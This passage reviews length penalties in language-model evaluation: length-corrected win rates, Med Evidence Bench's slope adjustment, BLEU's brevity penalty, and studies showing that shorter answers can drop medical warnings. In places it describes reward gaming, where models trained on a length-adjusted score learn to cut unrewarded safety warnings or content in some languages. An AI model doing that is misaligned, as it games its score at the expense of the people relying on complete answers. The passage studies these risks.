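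The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence was only suggestive (p = 0.07). This is better support than most length penalties have, because the ranking was compared with human preferences. But the voters may themselves favor long answers, and Dubois and colleagues treat the site as an imperfect standard.

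The correction also created a new way to cheat. Someone could cut a model's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a term that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a large value, which reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

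The method is fair only if answers should be compared at equal length. If a model wins because its longer answers are more complete, the regression also removes that advantage.

### One model at several lengths

A more direct method is to ask the same model for shorter and longer answers to the same questions, so that differences between models can't affect the slope.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, used this method for Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language medical test. They say the method draws on how HealthBench Professional estimated the relationship between score and length. The test includes 852 short clinical scenarios and 365 laboratory reports for a model to interpret. As in HealthBench, answers earn points for meeting doctors' criteria, but any safety-critical error reduces that question's score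 to zero.

They gave two models a third of these questions with three prompts, asking for a "concise but complete" interpretation, just an interpretation, or a detailed one. The median answer grew from about 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max. The table shows how much scores rose, on a 100-point scale, for every 500 additional characters, with 95% confidence intervals.

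| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical scenarios | 4.0 (2.8 to 5.2) | 2.1 (1.2 to 3.0) |
| Laboratory reports | 2.6 (1.6 to 3.6) | 2.9 (1.7 to 4.2) |

The average slope is 2.9 points per 500 characters, or 5.75 × 10⁻⁵ per character on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues applied this slope to all ten systems in the benchmark. An answer loses points if it is longer than the median answer for its question type and gains points if it is shorter. The median was 1,151 characters for scenarios and 1,730 for laboratory reports.

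The order of the ten systems on laboratory reports didn't change. On scenarios, three pairs of systems swapped places. These are the top six before adjustment:

| System | Average characters | Raw score | Adjusted score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 1,173 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 2,181 | 45.3 | 40.7 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,655 | 44.8 | 42.6 | 3 | 3 |
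| Kimi-K3 | 933 | 44.2 | 45.6 | 4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,291 | 37.8 | 37.6 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 749 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 6 | 5 |

Kimi-K3 would pass Doubao with a deduction of only about half a point per 500 characters, which is below all four confidence intervals, so its rise doesn't depend on the exact slope. The order of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional is less robust, because a slightly lower slope would reverse it.

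The adjustment has some of the same side effects as OpenAI's. An empty answer would score 9.9 points on a laboratory report, more than half the adjusted score of the lowest-ranked system. Zhao and colleagues also set a minimum of zero for each answer's score, so an answer already at zero can get longer with no further penalty.

Zhao and colleagues point out a more serious limitation. A prompt that asks for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length. If the detailed answers scored higher because they included more of the recommendations that doctors wanted, deducting the full slope takes away points those answers deserved. Zhao and colleagues therefore present the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis of how much the ranking depends on length. Guo and Vosoughi allowed for the same problem in their correction for summaries, which worked best when it removed only a quarter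 of the estimated length effect.

### Characters in different languages

A penalty slope or target length measured in characters doesn't carry over from one language to another, because Chinese needs far fewer characters than English for the same content. A typical Med Evidence Bench answer has 1,151 characters in Chinese and would earn a bonus under OpenAI's 2,000-character threshold, but the same answer in English would probably exceed it.

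HealthBench has conversations in 49 languages, but its length formula doesn't account for language. Suppose a 3,000-character English answer becomes 3,450 characters in a wordier language. The original HealthBench deducts 2.99 points per 500 characters, so the longer version would score 2.7 points lower despite having the same content. Rankings of models that all answer in the same languages should be little affected, but comparisons between languages could be misleading. A model trained on the adjusted score would have a stronger incentive to leave out content in some languages than in others. Measuring length relative to a typical answer in each language would avoid this.

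### When systems are tuned to the penalty

A length penalty that works for ranking finished systems can fail once developers tune a system to it. The longest record of this failure is for BLEU's penalty on short output in machine translation.

BLEU's brevity penalty compares total lengths over a whole test set, so one system could skip 8 to 10% of its input without a significant loss in score. Chiang and colleagues found that the same flaw can break a common test for comparing two systems, which swaps one system's sentences into the other's output, one at a time, and checks whether BLEU rises. If the output is slightly too long overall, a single short sentence never triggers the penalty, however much it leaves out. In one comparison, where the two outputs were 102% and 97% as long as the references, each system came out significantly better than the other.

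After they retrained the translation system on their stricter penalty, which gives no credit for length beyond each sentence's reference, the system almost stopped skipping sentences. China's national translation evaluation soon adopted the stricter penalty, according to *Introduction to China's CWMT2008 Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2009).

Scoring each sentence separately stops long translations from making up for short ones, but it can make every translation too short. *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2012) traced this problem to two causes.

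- **An unbalanced formula.** Many single sentences share no four-word sequence with their reference, which would make their BLEU score zero. The sentence-level version avoids this by adding one match and one sequence to each count. If nothing matches, a five-word output, which has two four-word sequences, then gets a precision of 1/3, while a 20-word output gets 1/18. Precision rises, especially for short outputs, but the brevity penalty stays the same and so matters less.
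- **No view of the total.** A sentence that runs longer than its reference usually loses precision. It gets no credit for making up for short translations elsewhere, so each sentence tends to stay on the short side.

The table shows the length of the translations relative to the references in three experiments on Arabic-to-English translation. The last two used the same collection of talks, with the tuning and test sets swapped.

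| Score used for tuning | NIST data | Talks | Talks, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level BLEU | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| The same, with a different tuning algorithm | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.974 |
| BLEU over many sentences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sentence-level, with one word added to the reference length | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.991 |
| Sentence-level, with a bonus for long output | 0.992 | 1.024 | 1.033 |

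Adding one word to the reference length restored some of the balance and raised BLEU on new text by 0.04 to 0.65 points. The bonus for long output helped on the NIST data but overshot on the talks, where it lowered BLEU by up to 0.71 points. Combining three published changes made the NIST translations extremely long and lowered BLEU by seven points. Nakov and colleagues couldn't recommend one fix for all data and suggested choosing whichever brings the translations closest in length to the references.

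These gains show how sensitive a tuned system can be to small changes in a length term. They are measured in BLEU, which itself penalizes short output, so they aren't evidence that readers would prefer the longer translations.

Recent work with language models has found larger losses. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that answers 42% shorter were no more appropriate. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a model trained on rubric scores improved from 22.8 to 24.6 on a test of learning from supplied documents. When the reward also penalized long reasoning, the model scored 20.9, lower than before this stage of training. The penalty began at 8,000 tokens, yet the model's reasoning shrank to an average of about 4,000. Because the penalty applied to the reasoning and not to the final answer, the result is better evidence about the risks of training on a length penalty than about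 concise writing.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply combining a length penalty with a reward for correct answers often makes models perform worse. One reason it gives is that the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. A fixed penalty per word has the same weakness in written answers, since a complicated case may need a longer explanation than a simple one.

### Do shorter answers leave out what matters?

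Some questions need longer answers because they contain a mistake. For example, someone might ask, based on a satirical news story, which country will send troops to guard French institutions. Explaining that the story was a joke takes at least a sentence, while naming a country takes one word.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with neutral instructions and with ones such as "Answer the question briefly." Asking for brevity significantly affected how well 11 of the models resisted misinformation, with drops of up to 20%. Because the same models answered under both conditions, this is good evidence that the instruction caused the drops. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and a length penalty in a score may not affect a model the same way as an instruction to be brief.

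*AdversaRiskQA* (2026), which tests models on questions with false premises in high-risk fields, found a similar pattern without changing the instructions. Answers under 200 characters tended to be less accurate than those between 400 and 800 characters. This is weaker evidence, because the questions that drew short answers may have differed in other ways. The result also doesn't favor very long answers, and within each model family, the larger and more accurate models often wrote less.

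In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) found that limiting answers to 50 words in mathematics and 10 in reading comprehension raised large models' accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. But the experiment covered only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones. Any change of prompt is likely to improve results on such problems somewhat, since part of the original failure was probably bad luck. In reading comprehension, there was no sign that brevity helped large models more than small ones, and asking for the answer alone, without reasoning, lowered accuracy. The study shows that elaboration can cause errors, but not that shorter answers are usually more accurate.

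Omissions could do the most harm in medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a test based on real requests from doctors to specialists. According to the summary in *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), up to 24.6% of cases drew recommendations that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The test didn't vary length, and a model may leave out a recommendation because it lacks the knowledge to make it. Still, if most severe errors are omissions, cutting text at random is dangerous.

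Two smaller medical studies suggest that length is a poor guide to what an answer contains:

- In urology, *Comparative analysis of the performance of the large language models* found that the tersest of four models had the lowest score on general questions, largely because it left out qualifying details. But across answers, length and accuracy had only a weak correlation of 0.18, which could be due to chance.
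- For questions after spinal surgery, *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* found that experts rated longer answers slightly less complete, with a correlation of −0.22. Length had almost no relationship with safety ratings.

A penalty as mild as OpenAI's shouldn't discourage a short warning that the rubric asks for. On HealthBench Professional, a 100-character warning lowers the score by 0.3 points. If the matching criterion is worth 12.5 points, adding the warning raises the expected score even if it has only a 3% chance of meeting the criterion. The risk is greater for warnings the rubric doesn't mention, because they lower the score by 0.3 points and gain nothing. A model trained on the adjusted score would learn to drop them, along with the padding. A general instruction to keep answers short could also remove content that the rubric does reward.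 The shortest answers scored worst in MDIA's results, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute this to lost clinical content.

### The reader's time

Defenders of length penalties can reply that reading takes time, even when every sentence is useful. At 240 words a minute and six characters per word, an extra 2,000 characters take about 83 seconds to read. A doctor who reads 30 such answers a day would spend more than 40 extra minutes on them.

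On this view, the deduction for the complete answer about kidney disease is fair, because that answer takes as long to read as the padded one. The error is in the raw score, which gives both answers 60 points. A better judge would give the padded answer 54, so the complete answer would be six points ahead after the same deduction. This is a good reply when the rubric covers most of what readers need and the judge applies it well. It is weaker when the rubric is incomplete, because the penalty then takes points off for advice the rubric doesn't list, even if the reader would gladly spend the time on it.

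Extra text may also make mistakes harder to notice. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people to judge a model's answers to reasoning questions. People had an estimated 54% chance of noticing that a medium-length answer was wrong, compared with 31% for long answers and 25% for short ones. However, the study used only seven wrong answers, so differences between the questions could explain much of the pattern. The longest answer was 150 words long, much shorter than a chatbot's typical medical answer.

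Leaving length out of the score amounts to choosing a length penalty of zero, so a paragraph with a 1% chance of meeting a criterion is worth adding, however long it is. In training, this can make answers grow far too long. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to reason about sound recordings, with a reward that included a rubric and a length penalty. Answer length stayed steady with the penalty, but without it answers kept getting longer and training became unstable, without matching gains in correctness.

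Few readers would want no length penalty, but the penalty slopes in use don't measure how large a penalty they would choose. The slope in Med Evidence Bench is the rate at which scores rise when models write more. A penalty based on readers' time would depend on how much useful content people would give up to save a minute of reading. A specialist checking one dose might give up far more than a patient deciding whether to have surgery. In a chat, readers can also ask for some of the details an answer leaves out. They are unlikely to ask about a danger they have never heard of, so omitting a warning can harm them far more than spending a few seconds reading it would.
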